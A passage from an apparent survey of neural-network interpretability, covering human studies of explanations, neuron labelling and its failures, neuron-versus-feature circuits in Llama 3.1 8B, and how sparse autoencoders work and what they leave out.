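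People can also be worse at predicting a model when they have an explanation. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed crowd workers photographs that an image classifier had labelled wrongly and asked them to pick the label it had given from five options. Some workers also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to have most affected the classifier's output. In the first experiment, workers scored 81% without the maps and 73% with them. The second experiment used the same photographs for both groups and kept the groups separate. Workers scored 73% without the maps and 63% with them.

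The maps did the most harm when the classifier had confused two similar-looking things or had relied on the background. For example, it labelled one bathroom photograph "shower curtain" although there was no curtain. When the classifier had relied on the background, the maps lowered accuracy in the second experiment from 59% to 41%, though there were only 18 such photographs. Shen and Huang showed five maps at once, so it isn't clear whether one bad map or the number of maps caused the harm. They also don't know whether the maps misrepresented the classifier or people misread accurate maps. A user study can't separate these two problems without a faithfulness test.

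### Neurons compared with other directions

The most direct comparison of units using human participants comes from Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They compared neurons with learned directions in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They found the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as weighted sums of a few patterns, with no negative numbers in the patterns or weights. They preferred it to a sparse autoencoder because it is more stable, and because an autoencoder can learn directions that these layers' activations cannot take, since the activations are never negative.

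For each of 80 neurons per model, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images. They matched the neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants did the image-picking task with either the neurons or the directions. Of 481 people recruited, 392 completed the study successfully.

Participants can sometimes solve the standard task without working out what a unit detects. If the unit's top images all show fish and its weakest images all show monkeys, a participant can reject a photograph of a monkey by its category alone. In the later experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones.

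| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People understood the learned directions better than the neurons in all three experiments. Corrected for guessing, the second row implies that participants knew the answer on 70% of trials with directions and 52% with neurons. The gap for ResNet50 nearly doubled once the categories matched, so the shortcut may have inflated the neurons' scores. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials by hand and think they only partly removed the shortcut.

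To check that the directions affect the model's output, they also estimated how sensitive the output was to each neuron and to its matching direction. They found no significant difference in ResNet50 and slightly greater sensitivity to directions in VGG16. This is weaker evidence than an ablation, but it rules out the simplest way a more readable unit could be less faithful, which is by having little effect on the output.

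If a neuron responds to several patterns, the experiment replaces it with a direction for just one of them, so part of the improvement may come from explaining less. A full account of the neuron might need several of the ten directions, and participants never had to understand several at once. Colin and colleagues note that directions learned from a whole layer's activations still need testing.

The choice of unit also changed which model looked easier to understand. People did better on ResNet50 than on VGG16 with directions (85.1% to 81.5%), but there was no significant difference with neurons. ResNet50's directions were spread across more neurons, which is consistent with more superposition, so judging it by single neurons may have hidden patterns that people could recognise. The earlier finding that larger models are no easier to understand rests on single channels, so this result casts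 some doubt on it.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, measured completeness as well as human understanding. They compared neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier, with principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

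For each neuron or component, 22 participants saw two rows of images, one ordered from one end of the unit's range to the other and one shuffled at random. They had to pick the row with a coherent progression. On average, they did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer. This task requires less understanding than the others, because a person can see that images change smoothly without being able to name what is changing or predict how the unit will respond to a new image.

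To measure completeness, Dey and colleagues counted how many units it took to explain 80% of the variance in one layer's activations. They needed 42 principal components or 2,782 neurons. This comparison was bound to favor principal components because, by definition, no other set of 42 directions can explain more variance than the first 42 components. Like FVE, this measure counts variation that the model may not use.

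Dey and colleagues therefore also ablated units, starting with those of highest variance, and recorded how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. In most layers, it fell faster when they removed principal components than when they removed neurons. This is better evidence because it measures the model's behaviour. However, removing a high-variance component also removes more of the activation than removing a neuron does, so we should expect it to reduce accuracy somewhat more. A fairer test would remove the same amount of variance with components as with neurons.

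Principal components are probably not the best alternative to neurons. They are always at right angles to each other, so there can't be more of them than there are dimensions. Under superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some components must mix concepts, as neurons do.

### Clear explanations that mislead

A person can understand everything in an explanation and still come away with a false belief. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) with 200 participants, using logistic regression and decision trees. These models are transparent enough that the explanations were faithful, so any mistakes came from how people read them.

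Participants judged two statements, one about information the explanation gave and one about information it left out. For example, a counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would reverse a decision, as in "you would have got the loan if your income had been £2,000 higher". This does not establish that income was the most important factor, but a reader might easily think so.

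Xuan and colleagues tested four types of explanation. People best understood a chart of how much each input variable matters and a picture of where the model switches from one decision to another, but they also over-interpreted these two most often. Counterfactuals and descriptions of the model's structure were harder to follow but misled fewer people. Participants who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits, so asking people how sure they were would not have exposed the mistake.

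The same could easily happen with an explanation of a neuron or feature, such as the true but incomplete statement about the "an" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. Most studies of units test only what participants got from the explanation. It would help to add questions whose answers aren't in the explanation, with "not stated" as one of the options.

People also tend to accept a model's answer when an explanation comes with it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers with nearly 1,000 participants. Two produce heatmaps over the image, and two match parts of it to examples from the training data. When participants saw one prediction and its explanation at a time, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

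In a harder task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the category names so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After correcting for guessing, they knew the answer on about a fifth of trials. They still preferred a model with explanations, and wanted 6 to 11 percentage points more accuracy before they would switch to one without. Measuring whether people like or trust an explanation can therefore give a very different result from measuring what they can do with it.

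People may also do well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Medical trials control for this by giving some patients a placebo, and *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) did the equivalent in a study of 796 crowd workers. Each worker compared two models that predict Airbnb prices and picked the one they expected to be more accurate in practice. Bar charts showed how much each input variable supposedly mattered, but the placebo group's bars were random numbers.

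The placebo group was right 54.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% and 54.2% for the groups that saw the real weights of two simple linear models. Only the group that saw explanations from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input variables, did noticeably better, at 61.6%.

Workers shown random bars as a placebo scored 49.5% on one version of the dataset and 60.2% on a version with eight extra variables. Dinu and colleagues think workers may have ignored the bars and chosen the model with the lower error on screen. They did not test this, but that strategy gives the right answer on five of the ten examples in the first version and six of the ten in the second, which closely fits the scores.

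SHAP scored 69.5% on the version with extra variables, which is 19.5 points above chance but only 9.3 above the placebo. In a study of written labels, the placebo could be a label from a different unit. If participants do almost as well with the wrong label, the right one isn't explaining much.

### How far the evidence reaches

All the participant studies above used image classifiers or simple models of tabular data, and nearly all the participants were lay people. For language models, Colin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues in which one team member rated 162 neurons and learned features. The rater found the features substantially easier to interpret. This agrees with the results for images, but it is one person's judgement of clarity, and the study did not include a prediction task.

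The results for images may not fully carry over to text. People can see at a glance what nine photographs have in common. For a language-model feature, they have to read nine passages, and the common element may be a grammatical role or a fact about what comes next. The advantage of features over neurons could be larger or smaller in language models.

The participants' lack of expertise may matter less, at least for these tasks, because experts were no better at picking images and only slightly better at predicting the effect of covering part of an image. But an auditor can also form a hypothesis, run another experiment and look again, which none of these tasks allowed.

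Most of the tasks also involved one unit at a time, whereas explaining a behaviour usually takes many. According to *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023), explanations of image classifiers became much less useful to people beyond about 32 concepts, although existing methods used hundreds or thousands. Kim and colleagues ran into a similar limit with a method that uses a decision tree with 511 decision points. People in pilot tests found even a single path through the tree overwhelming. The final study asked participants to make only the last two decisions, so it measured how well they understood a small part of the explanation.

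If the limit of 32 applied to other units, the circuit of 26 attention heads for the indirect-object task would fit within it, but the roughly 100 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for subject–verb agreement would not. People might manage far fewer than 32 units if the units have no names. Reporting the number of units in an explanation therefore helps readers judge its intelligibility as well as compare faithfulness.

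### Replacing the reader with a model

The study of 767 vision units cost about $12,000, so testing every unit in a large model with people is out of the question. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the image-picking task. Their program uses an existing model of how similar two images look to people. For each of the two new images, it calculates

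d = average similarity to the strongly activating images − average similarity to the weakly activating images

The program assigns a higher probability to the right choice when the gap between d for the right image and d for the wrong one is larger. A unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 trials. The method's one adjustable number sets how quickly the probability rises with the gap. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it on 5% of the units that people had already judged.

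The automated scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 across units and 0.98 across models. The figure for units is close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimate even a perfect method could reach, given the noise in the human scores. Each human score came from only 30 people, so a unit with a true accuracy of 80% could easily measure anywhere from 66% to 94%. The researchers then scored units that nobody had tested, picked those with the highest and lowest scores in two models, and recruited 236 new participants. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

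An earlier version of the automated measure, from *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023), used a different measure of image similarity. It matched human choices moderately well in a network's early layers but poorly in later ones. On a related measure, directions found by clustering activations scored higher than neurons or SAE features. But the human data covered only neurons, so it's less certain that people would agree with that ranking.

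The usual automated method for language models scores a written label for a neuron or feature. One language model writes the label from passages that activate the unit. A second language model uses only the label to predict how strongly the unit will activate on each token of new text. The score is typically the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* applies the same idea to vision models.

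Suppose a feature responds to days and, less strongly, to months. Two candidate labels lead to these predictions:

| | We | met | on | Tuesday | in | March | Correlation with actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 5 | |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Predicted from "days and months" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.96 |

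The first label misses half of what the feature responds to but still scores 0.82. If the test sentence had ended with "in London", both labels would have scored 1. So a label's score depends on the test passages. Using only passages that strongly activate the unit can hide the same things as the extreme photographs in the image-picking task. A careful evaluation would also include passages that activate the unit weakly and passages that fit the label but don't activate it.

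The 0.80 agreement with people comes from comparing images without labels, so it doesn't apply to this method. A language model can use a label that wouldn't help most people, such as a long list of exceptions or obscure code. Its predictions also don't show whether a person would over-interpret a simple label. To measure how well label scores track human understanding, researchers would have to give people the same labels and ask them to predict the same activations.

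A high label score is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because the score measures only how well the label predicts when a unit is active. The model may not use the unit, and even features from untrained networks can get high scores.

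## Explaining with single neurons

Neurons are part of the model, and the values of all the neurons in an MLP determine its output exactly, so an explanation made of neurons starts with no error. It loses faithfulness when someone replaces a neuron's values with a few words. Neurons also have a practical advantage, according to Arora and colleagues, because researchers can follow the same ones throughout a model's training, while learned features take extra computation to track as the model changes.

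### How a neuron gets a label

Most labelling methods run many inputs through the model, record how strongly each one activates the neuron, and look for a description that fits the inputs that activate it most. A careful researcher then tests the description on new inputs.

For vision models, the candidate descriptions of a neuron often come from a fixed list. Network Dissection (2017) uses images in which people have marked where each concept appears, and picks the concept whose marked areas best match the areas that activate the neuron. CLIP-Dissect replaces the human marks with a model that scores how well images match words.

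Another language model usually labels a language model's neurons. The largest early effort was OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 in 2023 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the five that contained each neuron's highest activations, along with the activation on every token. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of the neuron.

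OpenAI scored the labels by having GPT-4 predict activations from them. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also noted that the labels describe only what activates a neuron. Two neurons that activate on full stops would get the same label even if one causes later layers to start the next word with a capital letter and the other is used to count sentences.

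Newer models need two labels per neuron. In the gated MLPs that Llama uses, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the input, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that a neuron responds to one input direction when its activation is strongly positive and to another, nearly at right angles to the first, when it is strongly negative. The 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B therefore need 917,504 labels.

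### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known warning about labels. BERT is a Google language model that researchers often use to turn a sentence into a list of numbers. Its final layer produces 768 numbers at a marker token at the start of each sentence, and Bolukbasi and colleagues called each of these a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and read the ten that activated each neuron most.

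Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, they were historical statements that began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

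To see how common this was, two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were a unit's top ten or a random selection.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
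| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets. The second row is more damaging because a random direction looked just as meaningful as a neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the study gave no confidence intervals. With samples this small, a 95% interval for neurons runs from about 61% to 91%, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between neurons and random directions. The gap between either one and random sentences is too large to be chance.

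Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the extreme end of any direction tend to come from the same cluster and may look alike even if the direction doesn't represent what they share. The datasets also occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences at the extreme end of a direction differ from one dataset to another. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

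The study did find some directions with a consistent meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. They found such a trend for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single dataset, but only 1.9% of pairs kept the same trend across all four datasets. This is still far above chance, but the words that most often kept their trend were common ones such as "can" and "is", whose trends would be hard to spot by reading ten sentences.

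These neurons were coordinates of a layer's final output, which has much less of a privileged basis than an MLP's hidden layer, so there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. The study is therefore stronger evidence against labelling from top-activating examples than against using MLP neurons as a unit. Its advice to test a label on several datasets and its use of random directions as a control apply to any unit.

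### Testing the labels GPT-4 wrote

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, so these labels should have been among the best. They read each label as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the label describes and nothing else.

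To check the first half of the claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. To check the second half, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the label. They also checked the test sentences by hand.

Only 64% of the text that fit a label activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the text that activated the neuron fit the label (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. Randomly chosen labels scored zero, so the labels did carry information, but they were wrong too often to rely on. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on "Thursday".

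The test is strict in that it treats any activation above zero as active, while GPT-4 wrote the labels from each neuron's strongest activations. A higher threshold would probably have improved recall and lowered precision. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar pattern in newer models when they tested how well one unit's activating passages can be distinguished from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from their top activations, but clearly worse when the passages came from the whole range of activations.

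A label could score 0.8 and still be this inaccurate because OpenAI's score used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but this lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing test sentences based on the label.

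They then tested whether the model uses the neurons in the way that the labels suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a group of neurons carries the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues built tasks like this for numbers, verbs, times and places, and compared three ways of choosing which neurons to replace:

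- at random
- by how well GPT-4's labels matched the concept
- by how closely the neurons' measured activations tracked the concept

Choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where labels did somewhat better. Choosing them by their measured activations worked far better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect.

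Huang and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit, partly because they never found a task where replacing one neuron was enough. But the third method succeeded, which shows that some neurons did carry these concepts and that the labels failed to identify them, so the results are stronger evidence against the labels than against the neurons.

Part of the problem is that the labels are worded vaguely. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could include all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Another label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it isn't clear whether a question mark counts. Huang and colleagues suggest writing labels in a formal language, such as a programming language, rather than in English. That would make them easier to test but harder for most people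 to read.

*NeuronScope* (2026) attributes vague labels to giving each neuron a single description. It breaks the first description into simpler parts, groups them into separate meanings, and revises each meaning by checking it against the neuron's activations. This should help with polysemantic neurons, although readers then have several labels to track per neuron.

### When a label comes with a guarantee

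Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how much data is needed to label a neuron. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, because it searches a list of concepts for the one that best matches a given neuron, whereas training searches for a network that matches a given concept. This lets them use the standard mathematics for how well a result on a sample carries over to new data.

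Suppose the list has |C| concepts and the researcher tests them on n random images. For each concept, accuracy is the share of images on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured accuracy is within r of its true value, where

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

The chosen label's accuracy is then at most 2r below that of the best label on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, r is 0.023, so the gap is at most 0.046.

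But accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts. If a neuron activates on one image in a thousand, a label that never applies to anything is still right 99.9% of the time. A measure such as the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron avoids this problem, but only images that contain the concept count towards n. Among 10,000 images, a one-in-a-thousand concept appears about ten times, and r rises to 0.73, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.023 again would take about ten million images. Specific labels are often the most informative, but they are therefore the hardest to verify on ordinary data.

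Yan and colleagues also measured how stable the labels were. They drew 100 new samples from the same images, with repeats allowed, and relabelled each neuron using each sample.

| Image classifier | Most common label's share of runs, CLIP-Dissect | Most common label's share of runs, Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% |

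Neither method is reliably more stable than the other. For Network Dissection on ConvNeXt-Base, covering 90% of the runs took an average of seven labels per neuron. Yan and colleagues therefore propose reporting a set of likely labels instead of one. They prove a lower bound on the chance that the set contains the right label, if that label is on the original list and matches the neuron better than any other by a fixed margin.

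The proof assumes the 100 runs are independent, but they all reuse the same images, so an unrepresentative dataset could skew every run. The guarantees also assume that future inputs come from the same source as the test data. Someone who resampled the Quora questions 100 times might have found "the meaning of songs" to be a very stable label for neuron 221. Yan and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean the match between a label and a neuron's activations, so the guarantees don't cover how the model uses the neuron.

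### Neurons against SAE features

By 2025, most researchers who traced circuits in fine detail had moved from neurons to learned features. Arora and colleagues reopened the question of which to use by showing that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage.

Arora and colleagues used a benchmark of subject–verb agreement with four types of sentence. In the simplest, the model should follow "The parents" with "are". A harder one is "The secretaries near the cars", where a second noun comes between the subject and the verb. Each sentence is paired with a version that switches the subject between singular and plural. For each type, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and another 40 to test it. They measured the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, and mean-ablated everything outside the circuit.

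To build a circuit, they estimated how much each neuron or feature affects the logit difference and kept the k with the highest estimates. They then varied k to see how small the circuit could be while staying faithful and complete. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two parts of the circuit.

Arora and colleagues first changed where they looked for neurons, using the activations before the down-projection (the MLP's second weight matrix). Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down-projection has mixed the neurons together. The activations before it have a privileged basis, and circuits built from them were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. This closed most of the gap with SAE features.

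The second change was to the estimate of each neuron's effect. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the partner sentence. It measures how steeply the output responds at each step, then multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation. This took ten backward passes through the model, and the results can be noisy in deep networks.

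The replacement, RelP, needs one backward pass. It freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at the values they take on the current input, so only multiplication and addition remain. For example, Llama's nonlinear function multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = −1.28 the output is −0.28, but the curve is flat there, so a method that uses only the slope would give the input no credit. RelP holds the multiplier fixed at 0.22 and credits the input with the full −0.28.

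RelP also corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two signals. If the signals are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its slope gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. RelP halves each figure so that they add up to 6, the actual product. These approximations only affect which neurons go into the circuit, because Arora and colleagues ran the final tests on the original model.

With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features. RelP helped the SAEs trained on MLP outputs only slightly. Neurons also beat MLP outputs when Arora and colleagues found circuits without the partner sentences, and in two Gemma 2 models. They describe neurons in the Gemma models as competitive with SAE features, a weaker claim than equality.

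The scoring rules favoured the features because an SAE circuit could include the error term whenever its estimated effect was large enough. This can raise faithfulness by adding computation that nobody has interpreted. The neurons did as well without an error term. However, the Llama test used one family of publicly available SAEs, and better ones might produce smaller circuits.

The result also covers only part of the model's computation. The neuron circuits leave the attention heads intact, so they don't explain how information about the subject reaches the verb's position. The analysis of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 did the reverse, explaining attention heads and leaving the MLPs intact.

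Grammatical number may also be an unusually good case for neurons, since it matters in nearly every sentence. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. The figure for neurons was 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B, which has many more neurons because it divides its MLPs into separate "experts".

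### Whether anyone can read 200 neurons

A circuit can be sparse and faithful and still be hard to read. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and even that number is low only because the circuit covers one behaviour. Dey and colleagues needed thousands of neurons to account for most of the variance in a single layer of an image classifier.

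Connections between neurons are even harder to interpret. When Arora and colleagues traced the links among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 links to get above 80% faithfulness, too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

Automatic labels help less than one might hope. Arora and colleagues compared the labels of some important neurons with what they found by reading the activating passages or by measuring the neurons' effects:

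| Neuron in Llama 3.1 8B | Automatic label | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, no. 4140, positive | Words indicating qualities or categories | Plural nouns in several languages |
| Layer 19, no. 12056, negative | Direct references to objects or concepts | Plural subjects in English |
| Layer 21, no. 10677, negative | The conjunction "and" before lists | In addition problems, contributes when the sum ends in 1 |

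The last neuron comes from a separate test on 10,000 addition problems. When one problem's sum ends in 1 and another's doesn't, the neuron's estimated contribution is higher for the first about 99.9% of the time. Nothing in the neuron's label indicates this. The label may fairly describe the neuron's top activations in ordinary text, but it would mislead anyone who used it to explain how the model adds.

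One reason explanations of single neurons fail is that the cause of an activation may be far from the token where the neuron activates. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured which earlier tokens contributed to the highest activations of 128 random neurons from each layer of the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The eight preceding tokens explained most of the activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, a label based on the words around the peak activation will often miss the cause.

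*ADAG* describes each neuron by how much each input token contributes to it and how much it contributes to each possible next token. It groups neurons with similar profiles, and language models write labels for the groups. In a test on questions about state capitals, eight groups had labels from both people and language models. Another language model predicted the contributions from each label, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real contributions. For what drives a group, human labels averaged 0.78 and automatic labels 0.77. For a group's effect on the output, they averaged 0.65 and 0.81, respectively.

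Eight groups are much easier to take in than 200 neurons, and their labels cover both causes and effects. But the researchers have to choose the number of groups, and an average over a group can hide differences between its members. The scores also come from a language model's predictions, and no one has yet tested whether these labels would help people understand the original model better.

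## Explaining with learned features

A circuit of neurons can be as sparse as a circuit of SAE features, but many neurons mix several concepts. Researchers train SAEs to get features that each represent one concept. But these features belong to a second network, which can lose information from the original model or divide it up in ways the original does not.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE converts an activation into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from that list. A typical SAE for Llama 3 8B has 131,072 features, or 32 for each of the 4,096 numbers in the activation. If x is the activation, the SAE works in three steps:

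1. The encoder gives every feature a score, W_enc x + b_enc, where W_enc is a learned table of weights and b_enc a learned list of offsets.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. The remaining list, z, holds the feature activations.
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds the results, giving the reconstruction x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The error term is x − x̂. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

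Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first part is the squared length of the error term. S(z) is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Early SAEs set negative scores to zero and penalised the sum of the rest. This penalty tends to make the feature activations too small. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, keeps the scores above it, and penalises the number of active features.

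For example, we can add a third direction, (1/3, −2/3, 2/3), for "the text is a question" to the French and legal directions from the first section. A French legal question might have the activation (3.5, 1, 0), which gives scores of 3 for French, 2 for legal and 0.5 for question.

| Features kept | Reconstruction | Squared error | Loss if each active feature costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, legal, question | (3.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 3 |
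| French, legal | (3.33, 1.33, −0.33) | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| French | (2, 2, 1) | 4.25 | 5.25 |

The loss is lowest when the SAE drops the question feature. Someone reading the two remaining features would correctly conclude that the text is French and legal, but would not learn that it is a question, because that information is in the error term. If the penalty were only 0.1 per active feature, keeping all three would give the lowest loss.

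### Sparsity and readability

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether using fewer active features makes explanations of image models easier to read but less accurate. They trained three types of SAE on three models and three sets of photographs. The table averages their results over the nine combinations of model and photograph set.

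| SAE type | Share of features active | Variance explained | Label score | Image-similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla (penalty on the sum) | 50% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

The label score adapts the method that OpenAI used for neurons. A captioning model first describes the patches of each image, so that a language model can label and score a feature from text. The last column shows the similarity among the images that activate a feature.

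All three types rebuilt the activations well, but none had readable features by either measure. The best type depends on the measure, since the sparsest SAEs had the highest label scores but the lowest image-similarity scores. A researcher could therefore conclude that sparsity helps or hurts readability by choosing the measure. The table can't isolate the effect of sparsity, though, because the type of SAE changed along with it.

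Chiaburu and colleagues checked their label score in a survey of 16 people, who labelled two features and predicted activations from the labels. Across 14 images, the automated and human scores correlated at 0.62, but with so few images the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Low label scores may also be partly due to the short captions, which omit much of what is in a patch.

### What the features leave out

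A larger dictionary reduces the error term, but only up to a point. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the remaining error in public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear function fitted to predict the error term from the original activation typically accounted for about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict, and a linear function often explained around 90% of its variance.

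In the worked example, the missing question feature leaves an error that is a linear function of the activation. Linearly predictable error is therefore a sign of features that a larger dictionary might add. Engels and colleagues call the rest nonlinear error, and it is more worrying. In the middle layers they studied, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude with the number of active features held fixed, although allowing more active features reduced it.

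New SAEs were trained on each kind of error to test whether the two differ. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These gaps are modest, so the nonlinear error may still contain some ordinary features. Both kinds of error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so a feature explanation that ignores the error term leaves out something the model uses.

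Later work reduced the error by training SAEs on text from a single field. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size, recovered more of the model's loss and left less linear error. Their features included "taste sensations" and "infectious mononucleosis". An SAE trained on medical text ought to do better on medical text, so this is weak evidence about SAEs in general. But the approach is useful for someone who only needs to explain a model's behaviour in one field.

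General-purpose dictionaries can miss much of what a model has learned. O'Neill and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

One possible reason is that some concepts need more than one dimension. The days of the week, for instance, can form a circle in activation space. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows that an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering a circle with dozens of features that each respond to a short arc. Those features are then unavailable for rarer concepts.

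Their model assumes that the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each concept falls as n^−β when n features cover it. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that an SAE with N features discovers grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, an SAE with ten times as many features finds about 6.3 times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was many-dimensional, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, which may be more realistic, extra features soon stopped helping.

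### Features that split or fail to fire

The sparsity penalty also affects which concepts get their own feature. If a dictionary has separate features for French and legal text, a French contract needs both to be active. A single "French contract" feature could represent the same text at half the penalty, so training favors learning that feature if the SAE has room for it, even if the model itself handles language and subject separately.

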